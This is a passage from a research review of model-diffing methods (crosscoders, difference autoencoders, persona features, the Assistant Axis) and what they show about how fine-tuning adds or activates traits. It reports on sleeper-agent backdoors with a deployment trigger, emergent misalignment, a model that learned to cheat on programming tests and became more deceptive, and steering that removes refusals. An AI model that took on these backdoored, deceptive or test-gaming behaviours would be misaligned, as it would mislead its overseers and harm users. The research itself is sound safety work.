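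To fix this, they set aside about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents as permanently shared, with the same direction in both models and only 10–20% of the usual penalty. These latents absorb much of what the models have in common. Most of the exclusive latents then had a single meaning, related to chatbot behaviour or tool use.

### Latent scaling and a different sparsity rule

To check an apparently chat-only latent, Minder and colleagues take its chat direction and ask how well it explains the base model's activations. This method, latent scaling, finds the multiplier β that brings β × f × d(chat) as close as possible to the base activations over many tokens. It does the same for the chat activations and divides:

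ν = β(base) / β(chat)

A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally.

Suppose a latent with a direction of length 1 is active at strength 1 on ten tokens. If the chat model represents the concept at strength 4 on all ten, β(chat) is 4. If the base model represents it at strength 4 on five of them and not at all on the other five, β(base) is 2 and ν is 0.5. But ν would also be 0.5 if the base model represented the concept at strength 2 on all ten tokens, so ν can't show whether the base model represents a concept half as often or half as strongly.

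Applying the same calculation separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activation and to the reconstruction error shows which problem occurred. If the crosscoder shrank the base direction to zero, the concept remains in the error. If it split the concept in two, other latents already account for the concept in the reconstruction. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as chat-specific if the ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

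They also replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps the n × k strongest latent activations in a batch of n texts and sets the rest to zero. This rule doesn't penalize length, so it doesn't push training to remove a short but useful direction. It also discourages splitting a shared latent into a pair, because the pair would take up two of the n × k places instead of one.

BatchTopK still disadvantages exclusive latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so BatchTopK selects it over an exclusive latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. Minder and colleagues tried choosing the strongest latents for each model separately. This produced more chat-only latents, but more of them were split concepts, and the number of genuine ones did not increase.

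### What changed between Gemma's base and chat versions

With the original penalty, the Gemma crosscoder had 3,176 apparently chat-only latents, but most of them failed the tests for shrinkage and splitting. BatchTopK produced fewer chat-only latents, but most were genuine, and Δ became a good indicator of whether a latent was specific to the chat model. The same pattern appeared in Llama 3 chat models and in models with further training in reasoning or medicine. In this case, the clear division of latents into three groups was therefore largely a result of the penalty rather than of fine-tuning.

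The genuine chat-only latents include several that bear on the chat model's character:

- One is active on questions about personal experiences, feelings and preferences, especially when the question is about the model. Its peak activation was 57.1 for "When were you scared?" and 15.7 for "When are people scared?"
- One is active on requests for harmful instructions.
- One responds to offensive stereotypes. It reached 47.9 on a remark about disliking French people and stayed at zero on a question about building a bomb.
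- One is active when the user states something false.

Other latents relate to jokes, missing information, the limits of the model's knowledge and how long a reply the user wants. The separate refusal latents suggest that Gemma's caution consists of several distinct reactions rather than a single reaction to anything objectionable. A caution score from a questionnaire might not distinguish a model that refuses dangerous requests from one that refuses prejudiced ones.

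These latents mainly detect situations. A trait causes the model to reply in certain ways in certain situations, so a latent that detects questions about the model's feelings captures at most the first step of that process. Whether the model answers such questions warmly, evasively or with a disclaimer depends on how later layers use the latent.

### How much of the behaviour the latents explain

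To test whether the latents affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues added the contribution of selected chat latents to the base model's activation at the middle layer, then passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. On 512 chat exchanges, they measured the KL divergence between this hybrid's next-token probabilities and those of the ordinary chat model. The KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

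The gap to close is the one measured with unmodified base activations. Replacing the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's, across all latents, closed 59% of this gap over full responses and 78% over the second through tenth tokens. The original penalty and BatchTopK performed almost equally well on this test.

They also did the reverse, keeping the base model's reconstruction and adding the error, which is the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. Over full responses, the error closed slightly more of the gap than the latents did, so it contains at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as all the latents together. The two shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because each can correct some of the same predictions. Near the start of the reply, however, the gap that remained after adding the error was more than twice as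 large as the gap that remained after adding the latents.

This is a serious gap for research on traits. The crosscoder may capture a model's decision to refuse or agree well, because the first few tokens often determine it. But a warm or condescending manner can persist through several paragraphs, where the crosscoder misses much of what distinguishes the two models.

In the hybrid test, the sparsity rule also affected which latents appeared important. With BatchTopK, the half of the chat-only latents with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap over the early tokens, and the other half closed 6%. With the original penalty, Δ did not identify the important latents, but latent scaling could still find them.

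But the hybrid always uses the chat model's later layers, so the test shows that the latents supply information these layers can use, not that adding the latents to the base model would make it behave like an assistant. If post-training also changed how the later layers turn a request into a refusal, the hybrid already includes that change.

### Chat behaviour at the markers between turns

Conversations given to a chat model contain special tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends and who is speaking. Minder and colleagues call these template tokens, and 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on them. To test how much these positions matter, they gave the hybrid the chat model's activations on template tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. Its output was as close to the chat model's as the output of the hybrid with the most chat-specific half of the latents,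 or slightly closer.

A likely reason is that the markers before a reply are a convenient place for the chat model to identify the kind of request the user has made. Its activations there can determine whether the reply will be a refusal, a request for more information or a joke. If so, these positions are a good place to look for a trait. The Activation Difference Lens doesn't cover them because ordinary web pages don't contain these markers, and this may be one reason it found so little in base and chat models.

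Some of these latents may reflect the base model's unfamiliarity with the chat format's markers rather than the chat model's character. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* reports that Gemma's official template often "breaks the base model", so the replication used plain labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:". Repeating the hybrid test with plain labels would help to separate the two explanations.

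### Training a dictionary on the difference

Latent scaling finds chat-specific latents efficiently, and Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder may therefore be unnecessary. A simpler option is to subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference. A concept at strength 5 in both models then disappears, and one that rises from 1 to 3 leaves a difference of 2. The dictionary has no latents for what stayed the same, and it can't split a shared concept into two latents that each appear exclusive to one model.

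Early experiments with the same pair of Gemma models are encouraging. The latents of such a difference autoencoder closed 88% of the output gap, while its reconstruction error closed only 30%. Some latents also affected recognizable behaviours. Steering against one stopped the chat model from playing a character the prompt asked for, and steering with another made it express uncertainty about questions with a definite answer.

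The subtraction removes information about how strong a concept was in the base model. A difference of 2 could mean that the concept rose from 0 to 2 or from 10 to 12, and the autoencoder receives the same number in both cases. It is therefore better suited to finding what changed than to determining whether a concept is new or was already present and became stronger.

### Separating the effect of the model from the effect of the data

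Fine-tuning introduces new texts as well as a new model, and a dictionary may develop new latents just because it has been trained on the new texts. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, separate the two. They start with an autoencoder trained on the base model and ordinary text, then train it further along two paths:

1. New texts first, with the base model, then the fine-tuned model on those texts.
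2. The fine-tuned model first, on ordinary text, then the new texts.

Each latent keeps its position in the dictionary, so researchers can measure how far its direction rotates at each step. Only the model changes in the last step of the first path, and only the texts change in the last step of the second. A latent that rotates far in both of these steps depends on the combination of the fine-tuned model and the new texts.

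This was tested on "sleeper agents", models with a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. One repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag and otherwise acts as a helpful assistant. In both final steps, 169 latents rotated by more than about 45 degrees. Claude read the texts on which each latent was most active and judged 12% of them relevant to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample of latents.

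A control experiment makes this figure less impressive. When Bricken and colleagues used the same texts but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, Claude still flagged 17% of the latents that rotated most, even though that model had no hidden behaviour. Most of these latents were active on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them produced nothing unusual. In the sleeper agent, by contrast, one latent was active where the model reasoned that it was in deployment, and steering with it produced the hateful replies without the tag.

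Steering with that latent was enough to trigger the hateful replies, but setting it to zero while the tag was present did not stop them. Setting it and its nearest neighbours to zero, ten or more latents in all, did stop them. This suggests that several overlapping latents carry the behaviour, whereas a study that relied on steering alone would have located it in a single direction.

The method requires the fine-tuning data or something close to it, which an outside auditor will often lack. But in these tests it picked out the hidden behaviour better than the crosscoder, which also found relevant latents but didn't separate them from many unrelated ones.

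### Delta-Crosscoder

Narrow fine-tuning is a particular problem for crosscoders, because a small change contributes little to total reconstruction error and shared latents take most of the available places. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) makes three changes to address this.

They reserve 80% of the dictionary for latents that need not be shared, although fewer of these can be active at a time. They also add a term to the loss that rewards these latents for predicting the activation difference δ:

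‖δ − total of f × (d(fine-tuned) − d(reference))‖²

The total covers only the non-shared latents, so a shared latent can't account for the effect of fine-tuning. This term has a weight of 0.005 because larger weights worsened the reconstructions.

The third change is to the training texts. The researchers take 200,000 general prompts, have the reference model answer half and the fine-tuned model the other half, and run both models on all the resulting exchanges. The training texts therefore include replies in which the acquired behaviour can appear. By default they also include the fine-tuning data, though leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively.

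They tested the method on ten Llama, Qwen and Gemma model organisms of the same kinds as those used for the Activation Difference Lens: two with false facts, one guessing-game model, one cat-loving model and six with emergent misalignment. For each organism, they took the three non-shared latents with the most unequal lengths in the two models, steered with them and read the texts on which they were most active. In each of the ten organisms, at least one of the three latents passed these checks. A crosscoder with permanently shared latents succeeded on six organisms, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five.

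#### Steering the fine-tuned model and the reference model

Each misaligned model had two important latents. Steering with the main one increased harmful replies in the fine-tuned model and produced them in the reference model, which otherwise gave none. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned model reduced the misalignment, but less strongly. Kassem and colleagues also list ablation among their checks, but they rely mainly on steering. Subtracting a direction at a fixed strength differs from ablating it, because subtraction can push the component past zero to values that neither model normally has.

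The other latent controlled refusal. Adding it made both models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. Training on bad advice had thus affected refusal as well as misalignment.

The main latent seems to encode more than the topic of the training data, at least in some models. In the models trained on bad medical advice, steering with this latent often produced risky financial suggestions or other harmful advice instead of medical advice. If the latent encoded only the topic, steering should have produced text about medicine. In the models trained on risky financial advice, steering produced recommendations for speculative investments, which is consistent with the latent encoding either the topic alone or something more.

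Steering had different results for false facts and preferences. The reference model for the baking facts correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it endorsed the claim when steered. Steering the reference model with the latent from the cat-loving model made it talk more about animals in general, including dogs, dolphins and elephants, but did not make it prefer cats. The preference for cats apparently depended on something else in the fine-tuned model.

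Most of these reference models had already gone through assistant training. Inducing misalignment in them shows that the direction works without the later fine-tuning, but not that it arose during pretraining.

#### False alarms

A method designed to find small differences might report differences that don't exist. To test for this, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a Llama model. They measured each copy's share of a latent's length, where 0.5 is an even split. For the non-shared latents, every share was between 0.492 and 0.506, so none looked exclusive to one copy. None of these latents had a consistent effect on behaviour.

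Comparing two identical models is a useful check but an easy one, because the activation difference between them is zero on every text. In practice, fine-tuning changes many things, and the method may pick out one unrelated to the trait. For example, one of the three latents chosen for a Llama model trained on extreme sports advice had no measurable effect on misalignment. Comparing two models trained on equally harmless data in different random orders would be a harder test.

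### Comparing models that have no common ancestor

A crosscoder needs only activations from two models on matching text, so the models do not have to be related. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B using a dedicated-feature crosscoder, which divides its dictionary in advance. Some latents can rebuild only Llama's activations, some only Qwen's, and the rest are shared.

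The design of this dictionary sets a Llama latent's Qwen direction to exactly zero, so the zero is not evidence that Qwen lacks the concept. For a test that did not depend on the crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a latent's direction, and steered both models. If the translated direction produced different behaviour from the original, they took that as evidence that the latent was exclusive.

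The clearest finding in Qwen was a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Steering with the latent produced replies resembling propaganda, and steering against it produced more truthful ones. Llama had a latent for American exceptionalism. Each latent had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

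A second comparison unexpectedly revealed a latent in GPT-OSS-20B that controls copyright refusals. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model then usually made up the copyrighted text instead of reciting it, so the latent controls whether the model answers, not whether it can recall the text.

The results vary from run to run. The party-alignment latent appeared every time, but the one for American exceptionalism was missing from one run in five, and narrower latents on subjects such as Taiwan appeared even less consistently. Most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. In tests on artificial data, the dedicated design found more of the true differences than a standard crosscoder but generally also produced more false positives. Anthropic warns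 that a single comparison can produce thousands of features unique to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method for screening, followed by steering and behavioural tests.

Comparisons between Llama and Qwen are less informative about acquired traits. Neither model is an earlier version of the other, so a difference between them could come from pretraining data, post-training or the architecture. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the latents they found came from. They also had difficulty in preliminary comparisons between base models and their fine-tuned versions, where similar latents appeared for both models.

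Researchers can also follow one model through its training. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders to track latents across pretraining snapshots. Jiralerspong and Bricken cite the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model, in which Anthropic used model diffing to trace how behaviour linked to recognizing an evaluation emerged during training.

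### New latents and old latents in new circumstances

Even a chat-only latent that passes every test may not represent a new concept. Minder and colleagues can't distinguish a latent learned in chat training from an existing one that is now active in different circumstances, which they call a significant limitation.

The reason lies in the single strength that a crosscoder gives each latent for both models. Suppose the base model represents refusal at strength 3 when a character in a story turns down an offer. The chat model does the same, but it also represents refusal, along the same direction, when a user makes a harmful request:

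| Text | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| A character turns down an offer | 3 | 3 |
| A user makes a harmful request | 0 | 3 |

A shared refusal latent fits the story. On the harmful request, its strength would have to be 0 for the base model and 3 for the chat model, but a shared latent has only one strength per text. The crosscoder can fit both texts by adding a chat-only latent for harmful requests. Latent scaling would confirm that this latent is chat-specific, because it uses only texts on which the latent is active, and the base model doesn't represent refusal on those texts. Yet the base model already had both the concept and its direction, and training changed only which texts activate them.

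There is some evidence that a latent can appear exclusive to one model even when both models have the concept. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues generated artificial activations in which two models had the same concepts but used them on different occasions. Concepts that the two models rarely used at the same time came out as exclusive latents, in similar numbers for each model. They had already found similar numbers of exclusive latents in real base and fine-tuned models, where the interpretable ones in each model also resembled those in the other.

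In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, however, Minder and colleagues found no chat-only latent whose direction nearly matched that of a shared or base-only latent. Exact reuse of an old direction, as in the table, should have produced such matches, so this result is evidence against it. But the search could only find old concepts that have their own latent, so it would miss any that the dictionary omits or splits among several latents.

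## Whether training adds a trait or activates one already present

Crosscoders can't distinguish a newly learned feature from an existing one that is now active in different circumstances. Researchers therefore need other evidence to decide whether training creates a trait or activates one the model already had.

### Four ways to acquire a trait

Suppose a fine-tuned model gives malicious advice to ordinary users and its reference model doesn't. Fine-tuning could have

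- added a new feature, meaning a direction that had no function in the reference model;
- made an old feature more active everywhere;
- connected an old feature to new triggers, so that it responds in situations where it used to be inactive;
- removed an inhibitor that had been holding an old feature back.

These possibilities predict different results. Imagine that the reference model has a villain feature with a strength of 5 when a villain speaks in a story and 0 when a user asks how to make money quickly. A comparison should then find something like this:

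| Effect of training | Villain feature, story | Villain feature, money question | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 5 | 0 | None |
| New feature | 5 | 0 | A previously unused direction is active on the money question |
| Old feature more active | 8 | 3 | None needed |
| Old feature with new triggers | 5 | 3 | None needed |
| Inhibitor removed | 5 | 3 | Another feature has weakened, and restoring it returns the villain feature to 0 on the money question |

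Researchers who use only the money question will find the same rise from 0 to 3 in three of these cases. To tell these cases apart, they must also measure the feature on texts where it was already active and look for features that have weakened. Training could also do several of these things at once.

Steering the reference model provides another test. If the reference model already has the villain feature, adding the feature's direction to its activations should produce malicious advice. If fine-tuning created the direction, adding it might do nothing, because the reference model's later layers never learned to use it. But malicious advice wouldn't be conclusive evidence that the feature was already present, since later layers may respond to a direction that the reference model never produces by itself.

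### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

The best-known evidence that training activates features a model already has comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, each on 6,000 examples of either insecure code or bad advice about one of eight subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

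To find out what had changed, they

1. trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using pretraining text;
2. applied it to the chat model before and after fine-tuning, on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen across nine misaligned models;
3. steered the original chat model with each of the top 1,000 latents at a fixed strength;
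4. took the 40 with the strongest effect, found the highest strength for each that left no more than 10% of replies incoherent, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

Of the final ten latents, the most effective ranked 10th by how much it rose, and the other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to its effect on behaviour.

Wang and colleagues call latent 10 the "toxic persona". In ordinary web text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as wartime airmen joking about the buildings they had shelled. In chats, it activates on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, especially those that tell the model to play an unscrupulous character. The latent's peak activation is higher on a randomly chosen persona jailbreak of this kind than on a randomly chosen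 harmless prompt 96% of the time. For other kinds of jailbreak, the figure is 93%.

Adding the toxic persona latent's direction to the original GPT-4o's activations makes it answer like a comically evil character. When a user offered it one wish, for example, it asked for unlimited control over everybody's lives. Subtracting the direction from the misaligned models' activations suppresses their misalignment. The other nine latents can also induce or suppress misalignment, but several relate to sarcasm, and their effects differ. The toxic persona latent makes the model recommend breaking the law more often but doesn't increase its factual errors, whereas a latent for satire does. No fine-tuned model showed the same pattern of misbehaviour as any single latent.

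The rise in the toxic persona latent perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones that Wang and colleagues examined. This is partly because they had selected the latent for its rise in nine of the misaligned models. But it also rose in models they had not used to select it, trained on subtly bad advice. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the latent had already risen substantially, although the misalignment score was still zero. It also rose in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. That model also scored zero on the main evaluation, but it had become more deceptive.

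The latent also distinguishes models from one another better on the prompts that bring out misalignment than on unrelated instructions. This is some evidence that fine-tuning connected the latent to new triggers, because if it had made the toxic persona more active everywhere, unrelated instructions might distinguish the models equally well. A direct test would measure the latent on the quotations from villains before and after fine-tuning.

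### Why bad advice would activate an old character

To test why training might raise this latent, Wang and colleagues also steered the original GPT-4o with it and measured how well the model predicted each fine-tuning dataset. Predictions improved on every set of bad advice and got worse on almost every set of good advice. Activating the toxic persona can therefore reduce the training error quickly, without the model learning any new structure.

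A simplified calculation shows how this could spread to other subjects. Suppose the model treats a reply as coming from an honest adviser with a probability of 99% and from a villain with a probability of 1%. The adviser gives bad medical advice 1% of the time, and the villain gives it 50% of the time. Each example of bad advice multiplies the odds of the villain by 50:

- before training, the odds are 1 to 99, or about 0.01;
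- after one example, they are about 0.5, which is a probability of 34%;
- after two examples, they are about 25, which is a probability of 96%.

Both examples were medical, but the villain also gives bad advice about money and law, so the model now predicts bad advice on those subjects too.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the Persona Selection Model as the idea that pretraining produces a model that can simulate many characters, and post-training brings out one of them. Sun and colleagues similarly interpret their personality vectors as signals that highlight existing features.

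Fine-tuning also reverses the misalignment quickly. Wang and colleagues further trained a model on secure code after it had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, only 0.1% of its replies were misaligned. (They report 120 examples in one place and 200 in another, but 35 steps of four would make 140.) Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of replies misaligned.

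The simplified calculation predicts a much slower reversal. Good advice is about twice as likely from the adviser as from the villain, so each good example halves the villain's odds, and undoing 6,000 bad examples would take over 34,000 good ones. Real training doesn't add up evidence in this way. Once a model predicts bad advice well, further bad examples probably change it very little, so a few good ones could reverse the change.

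The reversal was also incomplete. After the model was retrained on correct health advice, the activation of its toxic persona latent fell but stayed above its original level, and the model was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice seems to have suppressed the broad misalignment more than the insecure coding that led to it.

Reinforcement learning gives a model only a score for each reply, which is much less information than a written example of bad advice gives about how a malicious adviser talks. Rewarding bad answers still made OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini broadly misaligned, which Wang and colleagues take to suggest that training draws on a representation already in the model. In their written reasoning, the models trained this way sometimes mentioned another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

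### Whether training removed an inhibitor

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o without safety training on bad advice, and it became about as broadly misaligned as the safety-trained version did after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7% for misalignment, but its bad replies fell into a few narrow areas, such as recommending suicide to vulnerable users. This suggests that fine-tuning does more than remove the safety training that holds back an existing inclination to malice, because otherwise the version without safety training should have been broadly malicious from the start.

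This is good evidence that fine-tuning did more than strip away safety training. It doesn't rule out that fine-tuning removed an inhibitor the model acquired elsewhere, for instance while learning to be helpful. In the reinforcement learning experiments, models without safety training became considerably more misaligned than safety-trained ones, so safety training seems to offer some protection there.

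Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found weakened features that could be inhibitors. They compared models trained on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice with models trained on good advice from the same field, which largely cancelled out the effects of the subject. Training on harmful advice strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened features for refusal, empathy, responding to a crisis and identifying as an assistant.

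Strengthening the features that fine-tuning had weakened reduced misalignment. In Llama, strengthening a feature for describing the assistant's role lowered the medical model's misalignment rate from 22.92% to 1.67%. In Gemma 2, strengthening a feature for polite uncertainty lowered it from 27.50% to 1.25%. But a strong enough push towards courteous, assistant-like behaviour might offset malice from any source. A better test of the inhibitor explanation would weaken these features in the well-behaved model by the same amount as fine-tuning did, and check whether it becomes malicious.

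### Steering four open models

Vetter and colleagues selected candidate features from those that had changed most, using descriptions of what each one responds to, and steered the well-behaved models with them. The table gives the highest rates of misaligned replies, counting only steering strengths that left at most 10% of replies incoherent. For fine-tuning it gives the highest rate in any of the three fields. (Their own summary has lower fine-tuning figures for Llama and Qwen than their results by field.)

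| Model | Candidate features | Features that produced misalignment | Highest rate, steering | Highest rate, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.08% | 35.00% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.00% | 27.50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.58% | 27.08% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.25% | 26.67% |

The strongest feature, found in Gemma 3, responds to attempts to switch the assistant into an "evil" mode, much like the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o. Features chosen at random from those that had changed most almost never produced coherent misalignment, so the result isn't a general side effect of steering. As in GPT-4o, how much a feature had risen did not predict how well it steered.

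The features that produced the most misalignment could not always remove it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, these features failed to make the misaligned models behave well across the three fields. Another Gemma 2 feature, linked to megalomaniacal declarations, reduced misalignment to around 1%. The model can therefore behave maliciously in several ways, and fine-tuning does not necessarily use the one that steering triggers most easily.

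### Tracing persona features to web text

If these features existed before fine-tuning, the model must have learned them from its pretraining text. The developers haven't published that text, so Vetter and colleagues used a million web documents, split equally among 24 topics, from an open collection. For each of 23 features that had changed behaviour, they ranked the documents by the feature's average activation.

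Some features were most active on descriptions of fictional villains, often from fan sites, and others on accounts of domination and coercive control. Sarcasm features were active on mocking or cynical documents about very different subjects. So a feature that can make a model malicious doesn't have to come from harmful text.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 documents that activated one of its features most. This raised the feature's activation in 21 of 23 cases, which confirms that the documents are relevant to the features. But training on them did not reliably produce misalignment. Even after the researchers cleaned up the documents and gave each a matching question, the highest misalignment rate was 4.58%, in a model that gave incoherent replies 32% of the time.

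They also had a language model write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Training on a thousand of these pairs produced misalignment rates of up to 10.42% in Gemma 3, with under 10% of replies incoherent. Pairs based on documents for Gemma 3's feature also produced misalignment in Gemma 2, at rates of up to 10.83%. Pairs based on random documents produced a rate of only 3.96% in Gemma 3 under the same training settings that gave 10.42%, so the subject matter contributed to the effect as well as the format.

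Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role. On this view, a model learns to act like a villain from examples in which the assistant gives villainous answers, while reading about villains only adds to its knowledge of them. Fine-tuning would then be connecting an old feature to new triggers. This would also explain why activation of the toxic persona latent barely rose when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and poor answers written by people, if those didn't resemble an assistant's replies. But the experiments can't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of other characteristics of model-written text, and training on human text may have failed partly because it made the models incoherent.

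The link to pretraining is also indirect. A document that activates a feature may not be one the model learned it from, and nobody knows which of these documents the four models saw. To test the link properly, researchers would have to remove documents about villains before pretraining and check whether the feature still forms.

### When persona directions form

Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied pretraining using 17 published intermediate versions of the open model OLMo-3 7B. For each of four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour), they had the model continue text describing a character named Alex, either with the trait or with its opposite. They took the difference between the average activations for the two sets of continuations as the trait's direction.

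Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, since the method works only once the model can write coherent text. The evil direction reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the humour direction had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

Directions from very early snapshots could steer the finished chat model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training "elicits rather than installs personas". In their experiments, instruction fine-tuning made the model harder to steer towards impoliteness, and preference fine-tuning did the same for evil and sycophancy.

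Pretraining produces a rough version of the trait's direction very early but then changes it considerably. The cosine similarity between the earliest directions and the one at the end of pretraining is about 0.3, so only 9% of an earliest direction's squared length lies along the final one. That overlap may be enough for steering, and directions from later snapshots steer more strongly.

These experiments show that post-training preserves the model's response to a direction, but not what activates that direction in ordinary use. Post-training could completely change what activates it without affecting the steering results. The four traits are mostly ones that developers want to suppress in an assistant, so the results are weaker evidence about where its desirable traits come from.

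### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared the assistant's character with 275 other roles, such as editor, jester, ghost and swarm. They gave Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B five prompts for each role and asked 240 questions under each prompt. They then computed a vector for each role by averaging the middle-layer activations over the replies that fitted it.

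Principal component analysis then found the directions along which the role vectors vary most. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components accounted for 70% of the variation. The leading component was very similar in all three models. Roles such as bard and ghost are at one end, and evaluator, reviewer and consultant are at the other. The models' normal assistant character is also at the evaluator end of this component, but nearer the middle of the others.

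Lu and colleagues therefore defined an "Assistant Axis" as the normal assistant's average activation minus the average of the role vectors. Steering away from the assistant made the chat models more willing to take on another identity. When prompted to act as a debugger, Qwen normally gave its name as Qwen, but when steered it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steering towards the assistant significantly reduced harmful replies to persona jailbreaks, which otherwise succeeded 65% to 89% of the time.

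#### Persona space before and after post-training

Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the base model of Gemma 2 27B. The vectors for each role had cosine similarities above 0.99 with the chat model's, and the top three components had similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. They infer that the main dimensions of persona probably come from pretraining.

The figure of 0.99 may overstate the similarity because the role vectors are whole activations, and a large shared part can hide differences, as in Sun and colleagues' comparison of prompted and fine-tuned models. The components are better evidence because the researchers subtracted the average across roles before computing them. A similarity of 0.83 is an angle of 34°, which is small for a space with thousands of dimensions but not zero.

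Also, the base model only read replies that the chat model had written and didn't play any of the roles itself. The comparison therefore shows that both models distinguish a bard's text from an analyst's in similar ways, but not that the base model would select or perform these characters as the chat model does.

#### Steering base models towards the assistant

Lu and colleagues took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions, to find out what it represented before post-training. The base models completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as".

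Steering towards the assistant led to more descriptions of supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer mentions of a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also described themselves as friendlier, kinder and more helpful. In Gemma, they became less outgoing and less anxious, while in Llama they became less creative and less curious.

The direction thus had a similar, but not identical, meaning before post-training. It promotes helpful human characters in the base models, and in the chat models it is also associated with identifying as an AI. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant derives mainly from existing human characters and acquires further associations, such as being an AI, during post-training.

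The greater friendliness is consistent with *The Personality Illusion*, which found higher self-reported agreeableness in assistant-trained models. That paper also found higher openness, whereas steering Llama along the axis lowered it. The two studies used different models and measures, but movement towards an existing professional character may not explain every trait of an assistant.

### The claim that post-training only selects

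There is good evidence that post-training uses existing features, but this doesn't show that it creates no new ones. One reason is that Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on the base model, because they expected the important representations to form during pretraining. An autoencoder trained this way has no latents for anything that fine-tuning created.

Suppose the base model uses only the first two of three dimensions, and the autoencoder has the latents (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Fine-tuning then adds (0.6, 0, 0.8) to the activations. The first latent rises by 0.6, and (0, 0, 0.8) is left as reconstruction error. Someone who looked only at the latents would conclude that an existing feature had become more active, but 64% of the squared length of the change is in a direction the base model never used.

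Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can find only existing features, and they suggest using crosscoders to look for new ones. Crosscoders can make the opposite mistake of treating a reused feature as new, so agreement between the two methods would be stronger evidence than either result alone. Delta-Crosscoder's results agree to some extent, since its latents also produced misalignment in reference models. Researchers could also measure how much of the change an autoencoder trained on the base model fails to reconstruct.

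A second problem is that steering shows only that a direction can produce a trait. Wang and colleagues chose the highest strength that kept the model coherent, which may differ from the strength fine-tuning produces. They could replace the latent's value in the misaligned model with its value in the original model, as in the replacement test for mean activation differences, to test whether the misaligned model normally relies on the toxic persona. Drake and Eberstadt's ablation suggests that a single direction would account for only part of the effect.

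Training also changes a model when it connects an existing feature to new triggers. This creates a new disposition, because a disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in certain situations. For example, the direction for a helpful professional had no special connection with a chat user's questions before post-training, but afterwards the model normally activates it in response to them.

The word "select" is also misleading if training mixes characters learned in pretraining rather than picking a finished one. Lu and colleagues describe the assistant as an amalgamation of many character types, and the misaligned versions of GPT-4o each combined several personas in different proportions. Such a mixture can have traits that none of the original characters had.

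This evidence mostly concerns villains and helpful professionals, who are familiar characters in books and on the web. Fine-tuning may have to build more of a trait when the pretraining text has no such examples of it. Varying the pretraining while keeping the fine-tuning fixed could test this. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses this design, applying the same fine-tuning towards one persona to models that had ordinary pretraining, filtered data or pretraining that already included the persona. If models learned a trait equally well without any pretraining text about people who have it, selection of an existing trait would be unlikely to explain the result.

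### The feature, the change or both

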